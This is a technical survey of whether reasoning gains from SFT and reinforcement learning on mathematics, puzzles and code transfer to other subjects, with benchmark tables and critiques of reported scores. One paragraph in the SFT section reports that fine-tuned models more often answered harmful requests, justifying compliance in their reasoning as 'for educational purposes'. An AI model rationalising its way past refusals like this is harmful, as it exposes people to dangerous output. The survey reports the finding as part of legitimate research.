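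They then trained for eight passes. Scores on coding, science and instruction following dipped early on, then recovered and ended higher than they started. Stopping during the dip would have wrongly suggested that copying solutions makes a model worse at everything but mathematics. The model's responses became much longer and then shortened, and scores tended to be lowest when responses were longest. Early in training, the model often wrote at great length while trying approaches that failed. Later it checked its work more and spent less time on dead ends.

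Extra passes also mean extra updates to the model, so the researchers fixed the number of updates at 640, kept the batch size the same, and compared 2,500 solutions seen eight times with 20,000 solutions seen once. Training on the smaller set gave 59.9% on GPQA and 61.7% on AIME, compared with 46.8% and 48.0% for the larger set. Repetition helped, contrary to what the word "memorizes" would suggest. But when they trained for 16 passes at twice the usual learning rate and never lowered it, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics.

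The quality and form of the solutions mattered as much as the schedule. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base after training on different data:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Long solutions, checked for correct answers | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the thinking part | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
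| Low-quality solutions from the NuminaMath collection | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Long solutions to an arithmetic game | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

Training on the low-quality solutions lowered all four scores, including mathematics. That run is weak evidence about transfer because the model had no gain in mathematics to transfer. Training on the long solutions raised all four scores. Removing the thinking part of those solutions eliminated most of the gain in reasoning but none of the gain in following instructions.

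The best evidence that models learn habits of work from mathematics comes from Countdown, an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training data had no geometry, algebra or science, yet the model's AIME score nearly tripled and its GPQA score rose by nine points. Ren and colleagues attribute this to habits such as backtracking and checking, which appear repeatedly in long solutions to the game. Training on the game may have taught the model these habits, or it may have prompted the model to use ones it had from pretraining. This distinction matters for the later dispute over whether tuning creates new methods.

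Transfer also depended on the model. The 8-billion-parameter version, trained on the same long solutions, gained nine points on GPQA but only two on LiveCodeBench. An older model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained only one point on MATH-500 from training on the arithmetic game and lost 11 on IFEval. The weakest models tended to write longer responses with little or no improvement, even in mathematics, apparently because they copied the style of careful reasoning without the substance.

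Even strong models that improved after SFT on long solutions became more likely to answer harmful requests. Their chains of thought included justifications such as "for educational purposes", so the ability to work around obstacles apparently extends to refusals. Safety fell much less when the researchers left out the thinking part.

### Matching the number of attempts

Reinforcement learning also had the advantage of more training data in the controlled experiment. It trained on about 1.1 million attempts, over 140 steps with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. SFT covered about as many problems, but with only one written solution for each. Hou and colleagues asked whether this difference in quantity could explain the difference in transfer.

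They used Qwen2.5-7B and the mathematics problems from *DAPO*. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve tests of other abilities. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics, but worse elsewhere. The researchers then increased the amount of SFT data in stages:

| Rule for choosing the SFT data | Solutions | General reasoning compared with reinforcement learning |
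|---|---|---|
| One correct solution for each problem | about 15,000 | clearly worse |
| As many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found | about 39,000 | slightly worse |
| As many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, right or wrong | about 138,000 | about equal |

The source of the solutions also mattered. Hou and colleagues used solutions from a stronger 14-billion-parameter model and from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained by reinforcement learning. The copy was no better at mathematics than the larger model, but its solutions were closer to what the base model would write, and they led to better transfer. Training on the full quantity of solutions, with 90% from the copy and 10% from the larger model, did better than reinforcement learning.

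They attribute this to larger datasets containing more of the rare methods. They had another model label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138, and found that larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. As the datasets grew, the trained models used the rare methods more often on general reasoning tests and solved more questions with them.

In the full-quantity dataset, though, about 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions had wrong answers, and adding them still improved general reasoning. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these solutions contain correct steps. Some of the improvement may also come from practice at writing in a suitable style, which wrong solutions provide nearly as well as right ones.

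Some of the general scores look unreliable. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2% and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7%. The model fine-tuned on one solution per problem from the larger model scored 1.1%, and two of the mixtures scored 0.7% and 1.2%. Random guessing would give at least 10%, so even a model that had forgotten everything about law and engineering would score far above 1%. The grader probably couldn't read most of these models' answers.

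This affects the size of the gap the study set out to explain. On the five general tests with separate scores in the main results, reinforcement learning averages 43.4 and SFT on the larger model's solutions averages 31.6. Without MMLU-Pro, the averages are 42.9 and 39.3, and SFT on the reinforcement-trained copy's solutions averages 42.5, practically the same as reinforcement learning, even with just one solution per problem. Much of the apparent failure to generalise may have come from not stating answers in the expected form, a problem that affects many reported gains and losses in reasoning.

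The best SFT dataset also came mostly from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so making it required the method it was meant to replace. The experiment shows that a model can gain the benefits of reinforcement learning by copying, but not that any large collection of worked solutions would suffice.

### Why a model's own attempts disturb it less

Solutions in the model's own style transfer better, which fits an explanation that several groups now share. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* names on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, as the key mechanism, whether the method is reinforcement or supervised learning. On this account, SFT's problem is that the model usually trains on text it didn't generate.

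A short calculation shows why this should matter. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, consider all the ways in which a model could always be right about a given problem. Let $p$ be the base model's distribution over responses, and let $Z$ be the share of its responses that are correct. The distribution that always gives a correct response while staying closest to the base model, which they call $p_C$, keeps the base model's correct responses in their existing proportions and drops the wrong ones. For any other distribution $\pi$ that is always correct,

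$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \log\frac{1}{Z} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_C).$$

The first term is unavoidable if the model is to become correct. If the model solves the problem a quarter of the time, this term is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The second term comes from matching the teacher's particular way of being correct. Suppose a teacher begins every solution with a phrase that begins only one in a thousand of the model's own correct solutions. Copying that phrase alone adds $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, which is about five times the first term. Under SFT, every habit of the teacher adds to the second term, including habits that have nothing to do with mathematics.

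Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. The model need not end exactly at $p_C$, but it isn't trained to imitate a teacher's unfamiliar phrases. In 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues called this preference for solutions close to the original model *RL's Razor*. According to Karan and colleagues' summary, that work traced forgetting to off-policy data and found that models forgot more as their KL divergence from the base model grew.

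Huan and colleagues found the same difference in their own runs. On MATH-500, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.372 after SFT without thinking and 0.084 after reinforcement learning. On IFEval, which is unrelated to the training, the figures were 0.283 and 0.019. The model trained with reinforcement learning stayed close to the base model even though they had switched off the KL penalty.

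They also checked how the base model ranked each token that the tuned models wrote. The average rank changed by about 1 after reinforcement learning and by 10.6 after SFT without thinking. When asked for a resignation email to a boss, the reinforcement-trained model wrote 14 tokens whose rank had shifted, including "formally". An SFT model had learned to deliberate even on this task, which didn't require it, and wrote 158 such tokens, including many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm".

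The evidence from inside the models is weaker, because the measure used doesn't predict how much a model forgets. The researchers reduced the activity in each layer to its two main directions of variation and measured how far the average shifted during training. On non-reasoning tasks it shifted 36.9 units after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after SFT with thinking, although the first model averaged 53.2 on those tasks and the second 21.1. In the audit, the average shifted 7.5 units in one SFT model and 5,486 in another, though their losses on the index were nearly equal.

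Changing the data while keeping SFT the same is a better test of the explanation. Karan and colleagues start with an expert's solution and have the base model rewrite it repeatedly. They reject any rewrite that loses the correct answer, and otherwise accept it with a probability that favours text the base model is likely to produce. This gradually moves the solution towards the model's own style. On chemistry problems, SFT on the rewritten solutions gave better results than SFT on the originals, and it preserved more of the model's earlier performance on general knowledge and competition mathematics. It also beat self-distillation on both measures. Self-distillation is an on-policy method in which a model writes an attempt, then learns from the predictions it makes after seeing a hint or an expert's answer.

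This approach can also use problems that the model never solves, which are useless for reinforcement learning. An expert's solution can supply the method and be reworded as the model might have written it.

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) gives a mathematical account of the forgetting. It models reasoning as a walk through a network of states, in which most steps are routine and a few are the decisive ideas. SFT on a complete solution adjusts the model at every state along the path, including routine ones that earlier tasks also use, so it can overwrite what the model uses for those tasks. Self-distillation with hints about the decisive steps adjusts the model only at the states where those steps begin. The proof assumes that tasks conflict only over routine steps, which makes protecting those steps especially valuable. The proof covers self-distillation and applies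 to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

### What is left of the claim

"SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" no longer holds as a statement about the two algorithms. The clearest counterexample comes from Qwen3-14B-Base. Huan and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning and gained 11 points on LiveCodeBench, 15 on GPQA and one on IFEval. Ren and colleagues trained it with eight passes of SFT and gained 18, 19 and five points on the same tests. These results show that SFT on mathematics can produce large gains in coding and science. They can't show that SFT is better than RL, because the two groups used different problems and test settings and reported different scores for the base model.

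Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. In the audit, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with *DAPO* had an index of −6.8 on non-reasoning tasks, close to the −6.7 of LIMO, the SFT model trained on 817 examples. To counter the loss of general abilities during RLVR, *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) proposes continuing to replay general tasks and giving more weight to those on which the model is falling behind. On-policy training keeps a model near its starting point, but a long enough run can still move it far away.

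The claim still holds as a practical rule about default settings. Training a model briefly on a stronger model's math solutions will often make it worse at tasks outside mathematics, where reinforcement learning on the same problems would have avoided the damage. Avoiding it with SFT takes some combination of more passes over the data, more solutions per problem, a strong base model and training text close to what the model itself would write. Reinforcement learning meets that last condition automatically because it trains on the model's own attempts, but it has to generate a great many of them.

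## How far reinforcement on one subject carries to others

Learning from its own attempts may protect a model's other abilities without necessarily improving them. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement on mathematics improved scores on every other kind of test they tried, but in only one model. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked at many more models and also trained some on code and general knowledge. They concluded that gains pass between mathematics and code but don't reach law, medicine or finance.

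### Eighteen published models and three training runs

Hu and colleagues first tested 18 published models before and after reinforcement learning on disclosed data. They used four mathematics tests, seven coding tests and five tests of what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning: PubMedQA and MedQA in medicine, LegalBench in law, FinBench in finance, and TabFact, in which the model judges whether a table supports a statement. On average, pass@1 rose by 2.87 points on in-domain tests and fell by 3.19 points on out-of-domain ones.

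Published models differ in many ways besides their subject, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and used GRPO to train one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 coding problems and one on 40,000 questions from other subjects. These are the main scores:

| Test | Before | Trained on math | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
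|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench (programs using libraries) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
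| FinBench | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics raised six of the seven coding scores. Training on code did little for mathematics, and the GSM8K score fell by almost five points. The controlled runs therefore support only the claim that mathematics helps code, and the evidence that each helps the other comes from the published models. Neither subject helped with law, where scores barely moved, or with finance, where they fell. The medical results were mixed.

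Training on knowledge questions raised all four mathematics scores, mostly by about a point, but lowered four of the five knowledge scores. The model did learn during training, since its average reward rose by 71%. Hu and colleagues suggest that subjects such as law and finance have no common method, so practice in one helps little in another. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may also contain too little knowledge of medicine or finance for better reasoning to help.

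To explain the pattern, they had a stronger model solve about 1,500 of the test problems and another model label each step as planning, executing, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of subjects using the Jeffreys divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which is zero when two mixes are identical. It was 0.18 for mathematics and code, 0.29 for mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 for code and knowledge. Similar steps could explain why training on mathematics helps with code. But the divergence is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why knowledge training helped mathematics but mathematics training didn't help knowledge.

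### What the averages depend on

A few models strongly affect the averages. Two versions of a coding model called Absolute Zero Reasoner gained 30 and 25 points in-domain, and without them the average in-domain gain becomes a loss of 0.2. Three models lost between 23 and 28 points out-of-domain, and without them the average out-of-domain change is a gain of 1.3. Medians are a fairer check, because leaving out the worst results always raises an average. The median changes are +1.7 in-domain and −2.5 out-of-domain, so the direction of the finding holds. But eight of the 18 models got worse even at the subjects they had trained on, so they had no gain to transfer.

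Hu and colleagues also gave more weight to tests with more problems. The 7B Absolute Zero model improved on six of its nine out-of-domain tests, and its GSM8K score rose from 11% to 80%. Its weighted average still fell by 23 points, mainly because its LegalBench score dropped from 62% to 18%.

Jumps of this size suggest a problem with the format of the answers. The same model's score on MBPP, a set of beginners' programming problems, rose from 0.5% to 76.8%, although it was already a specialised coding model before the training. Guessing should score about 50% on TabFact, yet one model scored 4% before training and another scored 7% after it. Hu and colleagues cite a finance model whose PubMedQA score fell from 3.26% to 1.28%, but their full results show that the decimal points are misplaced and the scores were 32.6% and 12.8%. PubMedQA has three possible answers, so 12.8% is still far below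 chance.

The controlled runs have no scores this strange, but their starting point limits what they can show. They began with a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and it already scored 84% on MATH-500. If practicing mathematics teaches general habits such as checking, the model may have learned them before these runs began.

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had no such preparation. The model gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 outside it, both statistically significant. Hu and colleagues count this as confirmation because in-domain gains exceeded out-of-domain gains by about five points, as in the other runs. But that gap shows only that training helps most with its own subject, and the model still improved outside mathematics. Much of that improvement came from MedQA, where its score rose from 20%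 to 54%. The model could not have learned medicine from mathematics problems, so it probably got better at working through multiple-choice questions or stating its choice. Its MBPP score, however, fell from 56% to 40%.

Small differences are also hard to interpret because similar runs gave very different results. Two models that each made one pass through the mathematics data scored 87.1% and 72.6% on MATH-500. The trend within a single longer run is better evidence of some harm. After 100 steps the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere, and after 1,200 steps it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5.

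### Causal questions with all the facts supplied

A wrong answer about medicine may come from poor reasoning or from missing knowledge. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by putting every fact the model needs in the question. Each question describes ten yes-or-no variables, which of them influence which others, and the probabilities needed to calculate another one. The model must calculate that probability to within about 0.01.

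There are three types of question. In a garden example, an association question would be how likely the grass is to be wet given that the sprinkler is on. An intervention question would be how likely the grass is to be wet if someone turns the sprinkler on. A counterfactual question starts from a fact, such as the grass being wet, and is about how likely that would have been if someone had left the sprinkler off. Within each type, questions are harder when more variables affect the answer.

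Lu and colleagues trained models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on one of three types of question (association, intervention or counterfactual) and tested them on all three. At 7 billion parameters and above, models trained with RLVR did better than those trained with SFT on the types of question they hadn't trained on. They also did better on new questions of the same type for association and intervention, but not for counterfactuals. RLVR's advantage came from the complex questions, and SFT tended to do better on the simple ones.

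RLVR changed the models' written reasoning. To find the probability of one variable, a model has to sum over the possible values of the others, and nine yes-or-no variables have 512 combinations. Before training, models often tried to write the whole sum at once. Afterwards, the two larger models more often removed one or two variables at a time, and they made fewer mistakes such as assuming that two variables were independent. Removing variables in steps works for all three types of question, which may be why the method transferred.

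The 3-billion-parameter model rarely got a calculation right before training, so RLVR had few successes to reinforce, and the model learned to skip the calculation and guess. On counterfactuals, none of the models tried the standard method, which is to set up a second copy of the variables for the imagined case. Describing this method in the prompt made little difference. RLVR made the models better at using methods they could already use some of the time.

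The comparison puts SFT at a disadvantage because the SFT models learned to answer without writing out any reasoning. On association and intervention questions, even the original 32-billion-parameter model, when allowed to reason first, did better than its SFT version. Part of RLVR's advantage over SFT therefore comes from writing out the reasoning.

### From puzzles to olympiad mathematics

Several groups have found that training language models on puzzles improves their mathematics. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), which used computer-generated tasks, training a small model on games improved its algebra by 21.8%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on logic puzzles often helped with mathematics but had inconsistent effects on coding.

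The most detailed study of this kind comes from Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had been through SFT but not reinforcement learning, and trained it further on four kinds of grid puzzle, with no mathematics. It first learned from correct puzzle solutions written by a stronger DeepSeek model and then from its own attempts. They tested it on 100 olympiad problems:

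| Stage | Problems solved (pass@32) |
|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 16 |
| After SFT on puzzle solutions | 23 |
| After reinforcement learning | 29 |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 36 |

The two reinforcement-learning results come from separate runs that both started from the SFT model. The bonus goes to correct solutions that the SFT model would have been unlikely to write.

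A classifier labelled each passage of the model's reasoning on mathematics. Before training on the puzzles, the model's solutions contained almost no checking. After SFT, they averaged four checks and two tentative ideas. Ordinary reinforcement learning then doubled the length of the longest unbroken stretch of calculating and checking, but cut tentative ideas by 70% and backtracking by 80%. Adding the bonus restored much of the lost backtracking and many of the tentative ideas.

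These results fit the idea that work habits can carry over from one subject to another, as with the arithmetic game in the experiments by Ren and colleagues. But the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in earlier training, and the puzzle solutions it copied came from a model that was good at mathematics. Each step also amounts to only six or seven problems. On a larger set of 123 competition problems, the version with the bonus solved 49.6%, compared with 46.3% after SFT.

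### Training on many subjects at once

If gains from one subject don't reliably reach the others, developers can train on all of them. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order matters when subjects are trained one at a time. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on science and then on mathematics, its score on the science benchmark GPQA fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. With mathematics first, the score after science training was 40.8%. Mixing mathematics, science and logic in a single run gave 80.4% on mathematics, 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic, close to or better than training on each one separately.

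Three projects have built larger mixtures:

| | General-Reasoner | Guru | ReSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | about 230,000 | about 92,000 | about 16,000 |
| Source | Questions with answers on educational websites | Existing collections and new puzzles | 418 small programs that generate problems |
| Subjects | Mathematics, sciences, finance, humanities and others | Mathematics, code, science, logic, predicting what programs do, reading tables | Logic, algorithms, scheduling, spatial puzzles and others |
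| Checking | A 1.5-billion-parameter model | Rules, test cases and the General-Reasoner checker | Code written for each kind of problem |

In *General-Reasoner* (2025), Ma, Liu and colleagues began with about 5 million web entries. They used Google's Gemini models to find questions with short, checkable answers and to attempt each one eight times, then dropped those that Gemini always or never solved. Outside mathematics, a correct answer can take many forms, so they trained a small model to compare answers. It accepted 79% of the answers that Gemini had judged correct, while a rule-based checker accepted 22%. They also trained on the mathematics questions alone, which shows how much the other subjects added:

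| Model and test | Before | Mathematics only | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 47.7 | 56.9 | 58.9 |
| 7B, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 fields) | 26.7 | 29.8 | 34.2 |
| 7B, mathematics tests | 34.7 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| 14B, MMLU-Pro | 53.3 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| 14B, SuperGPQA | 30.7 | 35.6 | 39.5 |
| 14B, mathematics tests | 37.0 | 48.6 | 53.9 |

Training on mathematics alone produced more than four fifths of the gain on MMLU-Pro but only about half of the gain on the more specialised SuperGPQA. Training the 7B model took about two days on 32 high-end GPUs, so anyone repeating the work would probably find collecting and filtering the questions harder than the training itself.

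Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built the Guru dataset for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* by keeping 13% of 685,000 problems. They removed duplicates, then had a weak and a strong model attempt each remaining problem 16 times to find those that were too easy or probably had wrong answers. Training took about three days on 160 GPUs. Their 7B model averaged 43.3% on 17 tests, almost eight points more than the best comparable model. But 15 of those tests were in subjects it had trained on, and one logic-puzzle test accounted for over two points of the difference. On the two tests outside its training subjects, IFEval and LiveBench, it scored slightly below General-Reasoner's 7B model. The 32B version matched the best alternative on IFEval and beat it by more than five points on LiveBench.

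Removing easy problems may also limit transfer. Cheng and colleagues found that training on harder mathematics problems, rather than the unfiltered set, raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) reduces the data needed by having a language model write the problem generators. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring", and wrote programs that create problems and check answers. A model can write a correct checker for a problem, such as a sudoku, even if it can't solve the problem itself. After training on these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks, and from 11.2% to 14.3% on a harder successor, where always giving the most common answer scores 13.1%. Some of the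 keywords came from BIG-Bench Hard, so its tasks weren't entirely new to the trained model.

The number of different environments seems to matter. With the total fixed at about 16,000 problems, models scored 71.2% on BIG-Bench Hard after training on 25 environments, 69.9% after 100 and 75.2% after 400. The score was lower with 100 environments than with 25, so the choice of environments, or chance, matters too.

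ReSyn's gains in mathematics are less certain. ReSyn reports that the model's GSM8K score rose from 82.3% to 91.4% after training on puzzles, but Ma and colleagues measured 90.9% for the same model before any such training. The two studies used different prompts and sampling settings. Training on puzzles may have made the model more consistent under ReSyn's settings without making it much better at arithmetic.

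Mixing subjects doesn't always help. Hu and colleagues also trained their small model on 13,333 problems from each of their three subjects. Its scores rose 1.9 points in coding but fell 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 on knowledge questions. The larger projects started from models with more room to improve, and they selected their problems more carefully.

### Which subjects share gains

The clearest comparisons between subjects come from training separate copies of a model on the same number of problems from each. Cheng and colleagues did this with 3,000 problems from each of Guru's six subjects. Mathematics, code and science improved after training on other subjects, especially on easier tests such as MATH-500. Logic, program prediction and table reading improved little without training of their own. Yang and colleagues found a similar divide with 5,000 problems from each of four subjects:

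| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (approximate) | 40 | 10 | 21 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 19.6 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| Science | 62.6 | 36.9 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| Logic | 60.6 | 21.5 | 97.7 | 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 58.4 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 29.0 |

Both groups suggest that pretraining explains the difference. A model pretrained on a lot of mathematics can improve at it with training on almost any subject, but it needs to train on unfamiliar puzzles to improve at them. Yin and colleagues found that training on chat requests with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did.

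But much of the easy improvement in mathematics could again come from learning to give answers in the expected form. Ma and colleagues measured 68.2% on MATH-500 for the same untrained model that starts at about 40% here, and all four trained versions finish below 68.2%. The GPQA scores also start well below the 25% that guessing would give. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to false theorems went from 13% to 65% on MATH-500, and the researchers attribute part of the jump to the answer format. The failures to transfer are more convincing, because reinforcement learning on mathematics gives a model plenty of practice at finishing answers and still left logic at 30%, while training on logic itself reached 98%.

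The effect on law and the humanities is the hardest to judge. Hu and colleagues found that training on mathematics or code brought no gain in law. Ma and colleagues' breakdown of MMLU-Pro includes a 7B base model that another group trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Its law score rose from 25.5% to 30.8% and its philosophy score from 34.9% to 41.3%. But Qwen's own alignment-tuned version of the same base model did slightly better on both subjects, so the gains may reflect better answering of exam questions.

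Reinforcement on mathematics has the best record of improving other subjects, mainly code and science. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a 32B model trained mostly on mathematics scored 55.7% on the science benchmark GPQA, while Guru, whose training included science, scored 50.6%. Training on puzzles and logic seems to help mathematics more than the reverse. There is no good evidence yet that reinforcement on other subjects improves the reasoning itself in law or finance.

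## Code tuning and reasoning outside programming

Researchers credited code with improving reasoning well before reinforcement learning on mathematics became common. In December 2022, Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot guessed that training on code was part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models were so much better than earlier ones at writing a chain of thought and connecting distant parts of a text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) describe this as speculation in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They also point out that comparisons of finished models, such as the boxes study, don't control for the total amount of training.

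Training on code could plausibly improve reasoning outside programming because programs track quantities and separate cases explicitly, while prose often leaves the reader to do both. Petty and colleagues add that programmers use tools that catch errors, and that the same function often appears with different inputs, which might help a model learn to recombine familiar parts. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, call code more logical and less ambiguous than ordinary text. A model may have to follow values and conditions to predict a program well, but it can also predict much of the code by learning indentation, brackets and common phrases.

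### Adding code and replacing text

Three groups tested the idea by pretraining their own models. The third, besides Ma, Yu and colleagues and Petty and colleagues, was a team at the company Cohere, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*. All the models were small, and the groups brought in the code differently:

| | Ma, Yu and colleagues | Aryabumi and colleagues | Petty and colleagues |
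|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.6 billion | 470 million and 2.8 billion | 374 million |
| Training tokens | about 42 billion | 200 or 400 billion | 132 to 264 billion |
| Share of code | about a third | 0 to 100% | 0 to 90% when replacing text, 0 to 50% when added |
| Effect on the amount of text | unchanged | reduced | reduced in one experiment, unchanged in the other |

Adding code while keeping all the text tests whether developers with extra code should train on it, while replacing text with code tests whether the code is more useful than the text it replaces.

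Ma, Yu and colleagues trained a model on 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python. It beat a text-only model of the same size on all four of their tests outside programming. It scored 36.1% on analogies, against 32.2% for the text-only model, and 28.7% on legal questions, against 27.0%, but led by only 0.1 points on science. On logic it scored 40.9%, against 36.4%. Those scores match 9 and 8 right answers out of 22, so the difference may come from a single question.

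The code model even beat a 13-billion-parameter text-only model on three of the four tests. But Petty and colleagues point out that it had trained on about 42 billion tokens, while the text-only models had trained on about 26.5 billion. Some training settings also differed. More text might have helped as much as the code did.

Aryabumi and colleagues trained six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, replacing a different share of the text with code in each model. Their reasoning score combines 11 tests, including answering questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another and working out what a pronoun refers to. The model trained on 25% code scored highest, 3.4% above the model trained on text alone. The benefit lasted up to about 75% code, but the model trained on code alone scored 18.3% lower than the text-only model. These percentages are relative, so a 3.4%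 gain would raise a score of 50 to just under 52.

World knowledge fell by 3.4% when code made up a quarter of the training data, 31% when it made up three quarters and 86% when it made up all of it, because a model can't learn many facts about subjects like history from code.

The gain in reasoning depended on when code was used in training. In a longer experiment, a model trained on code first and then on 90% text did 8.8% better at reasoning than a text-only model. Starting with an even mixture of code and text and then moving to mostly text gave a gain of 8.2%, and also improved knowledge by 4.1%. Keeping the even mixture throughout gave a gain of only 3.2%. The exact sizes are uncertain, because these figures put the code-first model about 5% ahead of the even mixture, but elsewhere the study gives the gap as 2.9%. The models ranked in much the same order at 2.8 billion parameters.

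The kind of code mattered too. Replacing a tenth of the web code in a code-only model's training data with verified, computer-generated Python problems raised its reasoning score by 9%. Aryabumi and colleagues also tested the last stage of pretraining, in which developers give more weight to their best data. Including 20% code at this stage raised the reasoning score by 3.6%, while leaving code out brought no gain.

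Petty and colleagues tested both replacing text with code and adding code to the text, with five models for each mixture. In one test, the models turned sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas, including sentences that combined familiar words and grammar in new ways. Code helped in both designs. When code replaced text, the trend on the harder sentences in a version with simpler formulas was a gain of about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. The models didn't get better at balancing brackets, so they seem to have improved at working out who did what to whom.

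Code also helped with multiplication and other arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. When it replaced text, the benefit peaked at 40 to 50% code.

With more code, however, the models got worse at general knowledge, turning active sentences into passive ones, recognising what a speaker implied, and solving puzzles about imaginary situations, such as whether the devil controls a soul that the post office has lost. These losses appeared even when the amount of text stayed the same, so a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation. Petty and colleagues suspect that a model adapts to whatever makes up most of its training, and that a smaller share of ordinary language therefore weakens its language abilities.

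They conclude that code improves performance overall at a statistically significant level, but their test supports a narrower claim. On multiple-choice questions, replacing text with code significantly increased the gains on the tasks it helped most and the spread between tasks, but did not significantly increase the average. Whether code appears to help or hurt "reasoning" could therefore depend on which tasks are averaged.

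### Fine-tuning on programs

The evidence that code improves reasoning is weaker for code added later in training. Ma, Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned text-only models on instructions with and without code. Including code raised the 2.6-billion-parameter model's scores on logic and law but lowered its scores on science and analogies. With code, the 13-billion-parameter model gained up to two points on three tests but did not improve on logic.

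In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale. They took 14 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and compared four versions of each: the original, one fine-tuned on 120,000 programming requests, one on 120,000 general requests and one on a mixture. A version trained with code came first on 64% of the language and general-knowledge tasks and on 86% of the mathematics and code-understanding tasks.

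Two of the four versions had trained with code, so one of them would come first 50% of the time by chance. 64% is therefore only modest evidence for language tasks, though 86% is more convincing. The programming and general requests also used different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of writing an answer as code.

Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Code Is Equal*, looked at whether some programs are better training data than others. They measured programs by cyclomatic complexity and logical lines of code. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent routes through a program, so a function that runs straight through scores 1 and each `if` or loop adds 1. Logical lines of code count the statements and ignore comments and layout.

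They built one collection from different solutions to the same programming problems and another from different problems. They divided each collection into five levels of complexity, with a sixth set that mixed the levels, and fine-tuned six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 8,087 examples at a time. Averaging their published scores on six reasoning tests gives these results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the sets divided by cyclomatic complexity:

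| Level | Same problems: complexity | Same problems: score | Different problems: complexity | Different problems: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 7.8 | 41.8 | 0.6 | 39.1 |
| Low | 9.9 | 42.5 | 0.7 | 38.2 |
| Middle | 14.0 | 41.8 | 2.0 | 39.4 |
| High | 20.6 | 41.7 | 3.9 | 40.9 |
| Highest | 43.0 | 41.5 | 11.1 | 41.1 |
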